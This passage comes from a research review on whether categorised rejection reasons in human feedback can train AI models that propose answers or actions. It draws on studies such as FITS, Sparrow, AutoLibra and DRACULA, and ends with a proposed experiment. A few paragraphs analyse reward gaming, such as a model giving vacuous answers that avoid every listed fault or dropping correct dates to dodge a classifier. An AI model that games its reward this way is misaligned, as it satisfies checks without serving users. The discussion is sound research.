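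Giving every combination of reasons its own label would keep the categories separate, but 16 reasons would produce 65,535 labels. The usual alternative is a priority rule, which Beesetty tested on 1,546 wrong answers. A language model looked for evidence of each type of failure in each answer, and a program then assigned the first type on its list that had any evidence. Half of the answers had evidence for more than one type. Across the six possible orders of the list, the share assigned to the dropped-part failure ranged from 26% to 76%, although the answers and the evidence stayed the same. If a developer used these labels to decide what to fix first, the order of the list would determine the choice.

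Allowing several reasons avoids this, but an empty box can then mean either that the fault is absent or that the labeller never checked for it. The annotators in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* had to answer yes or no for every category and cite evidence, which removes the doubt but requires 18 judgments per case. The final label included every failure that either of two annotators had marked, which catches more faults but also keeps each annotator's false alarms. For everyday use, a main reason plus any others that clearly apply may be a sensible compromise, as long as the developer also reports how often reasons occur together.

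### Turning comments into a list

People already explain what is wrong when they talk to a chatbot, and a list of categories can help a model find those remarks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, marked 101 pieces of feedback in a set of real conversations and sorted them into five categories: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praise.

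Given these definitions, the language model Mixtral found 134 passages, of which 58 matched the human annotation. It put only 38 of those in the right category. Without any categories, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched the annotation. Cutting the list to two categories didn't help, because the model then produced categories that weren't on the list.

The comparison exaggerates the value of the list because the version without categories also changed the request, asking for any text that revealed the user's satisfaction, with a rating from 1 to 5. Mixtral is also far weaker than current models. The five categories mostly describe how users react. *Rephrasing*, for example, shows that an answer failed, but not whether it was wrong, unclear or too long.

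AutoLibra is a method for building the list itself from open comments. Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLibra*, applied it to agents that browse the web, play games or work with people:

- A person watches an agent complete a task and comments on what it did well or badly, which takes less than five minutes.
- A language model splits the comment into separate points and links each one to the behaviour it describes.
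- Another model groups similar points into measures, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.
- A model then rates each attempt as good, bad or not applicable on every measure.

The researchers check the result with two numbers. Coverage is the share of people's points that match one of the ratings, and redundancy is the share of ratings that match nothing a person mentioned. They generate lists with different numbers of measures, keep those within one percentage point of the best coverage, and choose the least redundant. Coverage stopped improving at about six to ten measures. It reached 88% for web tasks but only 60% for simulated social situations, and it was less than five percentage points lower on comments not used to build the list. Removing the examples cut coverage by up to 30%, which fits Beesetty's finding that definitions and examples matter.

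Redundancy is harder to interpret because people usually mentioned only one or two things per attempt, so a rating that nobody mentioned may still be correct and useful. Coverage also can't reveal faults that no commenter could see. In an earlier analysis, experts attributed 25% of one web agent's failures to misreading the screen, but AutoLibra had no measure for this because it worked from text records of what the agent did.

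The list can also grow as the agent changes. In a puzzle game, Zhu and colleagues collected 18 comments at each of three stages. They added five new measures in the first stage, five in the second and one in the third, and kept the old definitions. A language model used the ratings to rewrite the agent's instructions, and the success rate rose by about 20%, although it dipped in the last stage. They did not test whether giving the model the raw comments would have worked as well.

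### A fixed list or free text

Reasons from a fixed list are easier to count than free text, and an ordinary classifier can learn to predict them. But people in a hurry may use a list badly, as hospitals have found with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. A doctor who overrides a warning is rejecting a computer's proposal, and often picks a reason from a menu.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where the menu of override reasons had 11 options. Doctors gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, which only repeats that they had overridden the warning. They typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and about two thirds of those comments were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh". A list of rejection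 reasons shouldn't include an option that fits every case, because people who want to finish quickly will tend to choose it.

*Other* is harder to leave out. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians chose it for 98 of 496 overrides but explained only 18 of those 98. Developers should at least keep *Other* separate from *no reason given*. Abujadallah and colleagues put their 151 unexplained rejections under "Others", which makes it look as if the list lacked the right reasons for them.

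Comments can show that a list collects the wrong information. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a warning about blood pressure treatment whose menu mostly offered next steps, such as repeating the measurement or talking to the patient. In some of the 98 comments they typed, users said that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug or that the recommendation was wrong. The menu had no option for either, although these reasons would help most in improving the recommendations.

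A short list with an optional comment seems better than a list or comments alone, provided that someone regularly reads the comments and a sample of the cases under *other*. A fault that keeps appearing there can get its own category. The developer then has to relabel some earlier rejections, or the fault will seem to have begun when the list changed.

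## Whether rejection reasons can train a proposing model

A fixed list of rejection reasons helps a proposing model only if training can turn a label such as *factual error* into better proposals. The label doesn't show where the fault is or how to fix it, so the model has to infer from the category what to change in its wording.

Suppose a labeller rejects answer B to the summer question and picks *factual error*. Developers could add that reason to the proposing model's prompt, train the model with the reason as an input, build a reward from separate classifiers for each reason, or train only the faulty part of a larger system.

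### Four routes for one rejection

The simplest method is to put past rejections in the prompt. Before answering the next astronomy question, the model would see the summer question, answer B and the words *rejected: factual error*. The model's weights stay the same, so the effect starts at once and ends when the developer removes the example. However, the model has to work out which of B's claims was wrong. The label may be enough if the model usually gets the date right and made a one-time mistake, but if it has learned the wrong date, the label could just as easily lead it to doubt the tilt of the Earth's axis.

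Alternatively, the developer can train the model to produce each past answer from the prompt and the label together. This is Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy with a category in place of a comment. The model learns to produce B from the summer question plus *factual error*, and A from the same question plus *accepted*. In use, the developer always gives it the label *accepted*. The accepted examples are the same whether the rejected ones carry eight different labels or one, so with unlimited data the reasons would make no difference to the model's answers in use. They can help only while data is scarce, for example if learning to tell false answers from long ones makes it easier for the model to recognise what people accept.

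The reason matters more if the model learns to repair answers. The input is then the rejected answer B plus *factual error*, and the target is a corrected version of B. The trained corrector repairs other rejected answers, and the proposing model learns to imitate the repaired versions. Self-distillation could also use a category instead of a comment, but *factual error* may not make "July" any less likely than the correct words around it.

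A developer who prefers to train with a reward can build one classifier for each reason. Each classifier estimates the probability *p*ₖ that a person would reject an answer for reason *k*, and the reward subtracts a weighted total:

$$\text{reward} = -\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

With invented probabilities, the two answers might score as follows:

| Answer | Factual error | Unclear | Too long | Reward, equal weights | Reward, factual errors weighted 3 |
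|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.80 | −2.00 |

If annotators give one reason per rejection, the probabilities of the reasons add up to the total probability of rejection. If the developer weights the reasons equally, the reward is the same as a single, equally accurate yes-or-no classifier would give. The reasons change the outcome only if the developer weights them unequally, or if several narrow classifiers learn more accurately than one broad one, as Wu, Hu and colleagues' completeness model did.

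The fourth route suits systems with several parts. Suppose a chatbot writes a search query, chooses a passage from the results and writes B from that passage. If the passage was right about July and the chatbot reversed it, the developer should train the part that writes. If the search found a bad page, training the writing part to distrust its sources would do harm. Because *factual error* fits both cases, a list for this purpose needs reasons such as *bad search* and *misread the source*, and the annotator has to see the intermediate steps.

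### Reasons that come with corrections

The closest controlled comparison dates from 2022, when chatbots were much weaker than they are now. For *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Meta's researchers built a dataset called FITS by paying crowdworkers to talk to chatbots that search the internet, on tasks such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. Workers marked each reply as satisfactory or not and wrote what was wrong with the bad ones. They also picked one of four options: the chatbot needed a better search query, it should have relied more on the relevant results, it had some other problem, or it had none. Depending on the problem, the worker then wrote a better query, selected the relevant passage or wrote a better reply.

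The researchers trained two chatbots of about 3 billion parameters on this feedback. BlenderBot 2 (BB2) has a separate small model for search queries, but writes its reply directly from the documents. SeeKeR writes out the relevant knowledge before the reply, so developers have one more component to train. For the yes-or-no labels, the table shows a method called DIRECTOR, which gives the chatbot a second output that estimates whether each possible next word belongs in a good reply, and combines this estimate with the usual word probabilities.

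| Feedback used in training | BB2, good replies | SeeKeR, good replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written reasons | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Better replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Yes-or-no labels | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Component feedback | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Component feedback and yes-or-no labels | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Component feedback beat every other single kind for both chatbots, and adding yes-or-no labels improved the results further. But none of the results show the effect of the category alone, because a worker who chose *better search query* also wrote the query, and the researchers trained the query writer on it. The category only determined which component was trained on the correction. In the first round of data, the three complaints made up 28%, 37% and 35% of the total, so the category carried nearly the maximum of 1.6 bits of information per rejection, while a search query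 of several words can carry far more.

Component feedback also brought more corrections. In that round, workers wrote 6,601 better replies and 5,179 better queries, and selected 6,875 passages. The researchers didn't use every kind of feedback in the same way, either. They trained the chatbots to predict the written reasons, which doesn't directly teach a chatbot to write a better reply. When they used the yes-or-no labels to rank several candidate replies instead of using them for DIRECTOR, SeeKeR's result fell from 55.5% to 53.7%. The choice of method can therefore matter as much as some of the differences between labels.

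The complaints that remained after training are better evidence for routing. Component feedback reduced the share of SeeKeR's replies with a bad search query from 11.9% to 8.6%, while training on better replies reduced it only to 11.1%. BB2's bad queries fell from 12.1% to 8.4%, but complaints about its use of search results rose from 18.6% to 20.8%. BB2 has no separate step for choosing a passage, so the researchers had to train the whole model to write out the passage as an extra task. A rejection reason that identifies a faulty component seems most useful when the developer can train that component on its own.

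The advantage may also be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. There, adding component feedback to yes-or-no labels lowered BB2's word overlap with human-written replies from 17.6 to 16.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, and left SeeKeR's almost unchanged. But word overlap is a crude measure, because a good reply can use different words.

*When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) used the same data to test whether a reason helps a model correct a bad reply. The researchers trained a corrector to turn bad replies into good ones, with and without the worker's comment. On new topics, the corrector's word overlap with the workers' corrections was 21.8 with the comment and 19.0 without it. The researchers then kept a fifth of the yes-or-no labels and corrections, and had the corrector repair other bad replies. BB2 then gave good replies 41.9% of the time, compared with 39.4%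 after training on the remaining human corrections alone. With DIRECTOR, it reached 45.5%, close to the best result from the full data.

Some comments, such as "You are talking nonsense!", were of little use to the corrector because they showed that a reply was bad but not how to fix it. Shi and colleagues therefore used only the 62% of cases that looked correctable, judging by how similar the comment was to the chatbot's next reply. Most categories on a fixed list are more like the complaint about nonsense than like a specific comment. The corrector read comments, not categories, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain if it were given categories instead.

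### Rewards from rules and error types

DeepMind used named faults as part of the reward for training Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions with the help of internet searches. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the researchers divided good behaviour into rules and asked raters about each rule separately. A reward model estimated the chance that a conversation violated a given rule. Training combined these estimates with a score for overall preference.

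The researchers also compared a classifier for specific rules with one for harm in general. The rule classifier had an AUC of 0.85 and the general one 0.77. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random violation above a random harmless case. This result fits the idea that narrow questions are easier to learn, but the researchers built the two classifiers differently, so the rules may not explain the gap.

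Translation researchers have large collections of error labels from professionals. In the scheme that *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) describes, a translator highlights each error and records its category and severity. The penalty is 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. Category affects the penalty only for minor punctuation errors, which get 0.1, and passages too garbled to analyse, which get 25. A wrong date and a clumsy phrase therefore get the same penalty if both are marked as major. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) also bases its rewards on severity.

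Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, trained translation models directly on such labels, without a reward model. For each highlighted error, their method minimises

$$-w \log(1 - p)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the whole highlighted passage, and *w* is 5, 1 or 0.1 depending on severity. The model can lower this loss by making a single word in the passage less likely, so it doesn't have to unlearn the harmless words around the mistake. It imitates the text before the first error and ignores the unhighlighted text after it.

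The researchers compared this with a method whose only feedback was whether each translation contained an error. Both methods used the same translations, along with correct human translations. The table gives scores on MetricX, an automatic measure on which lower is better.

| Training | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| Whole translations, marked as containing an error or not | 3.16 | 3.99 |
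| Highlighted errors | 2.88 | 3.97 |

Highlighting errors clearly helped in German but hardly helped in the other translation direction. Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time for German, without the human translations. Penalizing errors improved the score from 3.49 to 3.33 (lower is better), and then ignoring the text after the first error improved it to 2.94. The gains came mainly from knowing where the errors were. Annotators had recorded a category for every error, but training used it only to reduce the penalty for punctuation errors.

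Other translation projects use the category more directly, but not on its own. *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations* (2024) gives a model the type, position and severity of each error in the translation it is correcting. For *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), annotators identified the problematic words and named the errors from a list of five, including *mistranslation* and *addition*. The project used these labels to train a model that judges translations rather than writing them.

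### Reasons in the prompt

*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) collected people's reasons for accepting and rejecting proposals before a system acted on them. Nineteen computer science researchers used an AI system that writes reports on scientific literature. For each question, the system first proposed eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets. The participants chose the actions they wanted and explained their choices, then read the resulting report. Over five weeks, they made 8,103 accept-or-reject choices.

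The participants wrote their reasons in their own words, and language models later helped sort the reasons for rejection into 15 types. The most common, with 397 cases, was that an action made the report too narrow. Another 261 actions were rejected for going beyond what the participant needed. These two problems require opposite changes, and a plain rejection doesn't show which change is needed, so the reasons ought to help a model that proposes new actions.

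Rejection reasons did not help GPT-5 predict which actions people would accept. The researchers measured its predictions with the F1 score, averaged over acceptances and rejections so that the more common choice doesn't dominate. Random guessing scored 0.50.

| What GPT-5 saw | F1 |
|---|---|
| Choices by all participants | 0.614 |
| The participant's own past choices | 0.683 |
| The same, with the participant's reasons | 0.684 |

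Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. There may also have been little room for improvement. Five months later, 18 participants again judged the actions for four of their old questions. Their new choices predicted their old ones with an F1 of 0.672, and GPT-5 scored 0.664 on the same set. One participant had first accepted a definition of fall detection because it suited their audience, and later rejected it because they already knew what a fall was. A reason from the first session could not have predicted that change. Other participants were much more consistent, with one scoring 0.945, and GPT-5 predicted their old choices less well than their new choices did, so reasons might still help with people like them.

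In a follow-up study, GPT-4.1 proposed actions for new questions. Participants accepted 85.7% of the actions it based on their past choices, 81.7% of generic ones, and 74.1% of those it based on general preferences they had written down. The 95% confidence intervals for the first two rates overlap, and if those rates were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty.

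Past choices are therefore a promising guide to new proposals, but the follow-up did not compare prompts with and without reasons. Balepur and colleagues also changed only the models' prompts and did not train the models on the choices. The participants did not pick their reasons from a fixed list.

### Rejections of acceptable proposals

A rejection can also mislead training when the proposal was fine. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that suggests the next step to customer support staff, such as opening a procedure or sending a message. Staff either accept the suggestion or do something else, in which case their action records a rejection and a correction but no reason.

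To find out why staff rejected suggestions, the researchers sorted 9,370 rejections from four days into seven groups by the actions involved. Annotators studied 100 cases from each group, and the researchers estimated the causes for the whole set from these cases.

| Cause | Share of rejections | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Error by the model | 43.2% | Train on what the worker did instead |
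| Acceptable suggestion | 37.2% | Don't treat the suggestion as a mistake |
| Missing information or abilities, such as reading images | 6.9% | Extend the system, or leave the case to a person |
| Other | 12.7% | Collect more examples |

Many of the acceptable suggestions were messages that staff had made slightly softer or shorter. Some of the model's errors may also come from the software that assembles and shortens its input, for instance by cutting out a crucial message. By a rough internal estimate, these could account for up to 26% of rejections. Penalising the model for them could teach it to avoid an action that would have been right with the full input. Rejections marked with a reason such as *missing context* would go to the engineers who maintain that software.

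Adding 40,000 corrections to 170,000 ordinary training examples raised the model's accuracy on cases that staff had rejected from 14.9% to 25.7%, while accuracy on ordinary cases stayed at about 71%. Accuracy here means how often the model matched what the worker did, so some of the improvement may come from copying workers' personal habits.

Direct preference optimisation on the same kind of feedback lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 70.0%. Each training pair had the worker's action as the winner and the rejected suggestion as the loser. Borovkov and colleagues suggest three causes for the drop: many of the losing suggestions were acceptable, the pairs contained too many difficult cases, and the model could lower its loss by favouring whichever type of action staff often chose. Rejection reasons would help with the first cause, because a developer could drop pairs in which the worker had only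 changed the tone, but they wouldn't necessarily fix the other two. The researchers recommend graded labels or standard reason codes for future data, but they have not trained a model on either.

A valid objection can also apply to only one person. In an example from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training on this as a general fault would make pasta recipes vegan for everyone. The researchers therefore had a language model keep only feedback that should apply to anyone asking the same question. A list of rejection reasons could similarly separate *wrong* from *not what I wanted*.

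### Faults that the list leaves out

As with rubrics, a proposing model can avoid every rejection reason on a list without giving a better answer. After enough rejections for factual errors and length, a model might answer the summer question with "Summer is warmer because of the way the Earth moves around the Sun." This explains almost nothing, but no reason on the list applies, because the sentence isn't false, unclear, off topic, unsafe or too long.

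Counting only rejections for listed reasons would make training a proposing model on those reasons look more successful than it is. Suppose people at first reject 40% of answers for listed reasons and 5% for other reasons, and after training they reject 10% and 25%. Rejections for listed reasons have fallen by three quarters, but total rejections have fallen by less than a quarter, from 45% to 35%.

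In 19 of 566 conversations, or about 3%, Sparrow's developers found harms that their rules did not cover. Sparrow's measured bias also rose after training. These results show that a model can follow its rules more closely and still get worse in another respect, but they don't show that the rules caused the new problems.

Keeping an overall verdict in the reward gives some protection, since a person can reject an answer for a fault that nobody has listed, but the verdict has weaknesses too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models that predicted whether users of a chatbot would click thumbs-up. Some types of conversation got a higher share of positive clicks than others, so a model could score well by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the answer. Users also tended to skip the button after a clarifying question and click it after a final answer, which favoured long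 answers over useful questions. The developers decided to use these predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

A classifier for a single reason could take the same shortcut. If most rejections for *factual error* came from astronomy questions, it might give every astronomy answer a low score. Training methods such as GRPO, which compare several answers to the same prompt, would cancel out a penalty that depends only on the topic, but not a penalty on every sentence that contains a date. The model would then learn to leave out dates, including correct ones. Developers can check for this by asking people to judge a random sample of new answers without seeing the list of reasons, and to describe any fault in their own words.

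### An experiment to isolate the reason

To measure what a category adds, a developer would have to train the same model on the same rejections and vary only the label. The table lists five versions. It assumes that reading and judging a proposal takes one minute and that people reject half of all proposals. For each rejection, picking a reason takes another 5 seconds, writing a comment 30 seconds and writing a correction two minutes.

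| Version | What training receives for answer B | Proposals labelled in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Rejected | 6,000 |
| True reason | Rejected, *factual error* | 5,760 |
| Shuffled reason | Rejected, with the reason from another rejected answer | 5,760 |
| Free text | Rejected, "the Earth is farthest from the Sun in July" | 4,800 |
| Correction | Rejected, with the July sentence rewritten | 3,000 |

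All five versions should share the same 3,000 proposals. One group of annotators would give every kind of label for these, and the developer would give each version only the labels it is meant to have. The versions with quicker labels would then add more proposals until each had used 100 hours of annotation. Training on the shared proposals would show which kind of label is most useful, and training on the full sets would show which makes the best use of annotators' time. The timings should come from separate annotators who give only one kind of label, because someone who has just written a correction can pick the reason almost instantly.

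Shuffling keeps the number of times each reason appears but breaks its connection to the answer. If true reasons do no better than shuffled ones, the model isn't using the information they contain about the answer, even if both beat the plain verdict. Some shuffled reasons will still be right by chance, one in eight if there are eight equally common reasons. The developer shouldn't remove these matches, because if the labels were always wrong, the model could learn to rule out the fault given in each label.

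*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) used a similar control. The researchers wanted models to stop answering questions that the image didn't support. They expected carefully chosen wrong images to work better in training than random ones, but random images suppressed the fault just as well. The chosen images did go with higher accuracy on real images, so an experiment on reasons should measure more than the fault each reason names. The researchers counted an effect as real only if it exceeded a set margin of 0.05, which would be sensible here too.

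Self-distillation allows an even comparison because it can take all five kinds of label as text, but it may gain little from the bare word *rejected*. Each kind of label should therefore also be tested with the training method that suits it best, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation for verdicts and imitation for corrections. People should write the corrections, because a correction from a stronger model could pass on that model's ability instead of the content of the feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that when a strong model used feedback to improve a weaker model's answer, the result was not necessarily better than the strong model's own fresh answer.

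At the end, people who don't know which version produced an answer would accept or reject answers to new prompts. If the acceptance rate is 70% with one type of label and 75% with another, the developer needs about 1,250 judgments per version to detect the difference four times out of five. Detecting a rise from 70% to 73% takes about 3,550. At a minute per judgment, the smaller test would take just over 100 hours for all five versions, about as long as labelling the data for one of them. The developer would also have to repeat each training run, because acceptance rates can differ by a few points between two runs on the same labels.

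Part of this experiment could run on the public FITS data. The training set from the first round alone has 18,655 unsatisfactory replies, each with a verdict, one of three reasons and a correction. The workers also wrote comments on what was wrong. A developer could hide the corrections and compare training on the true reasons with training on shuffled ones. This would give a first answer for a very short list of reasons, but it would not show how the kinds of feedback compare at equal annotator time, because the same workers gave all the feedback in one sitting.
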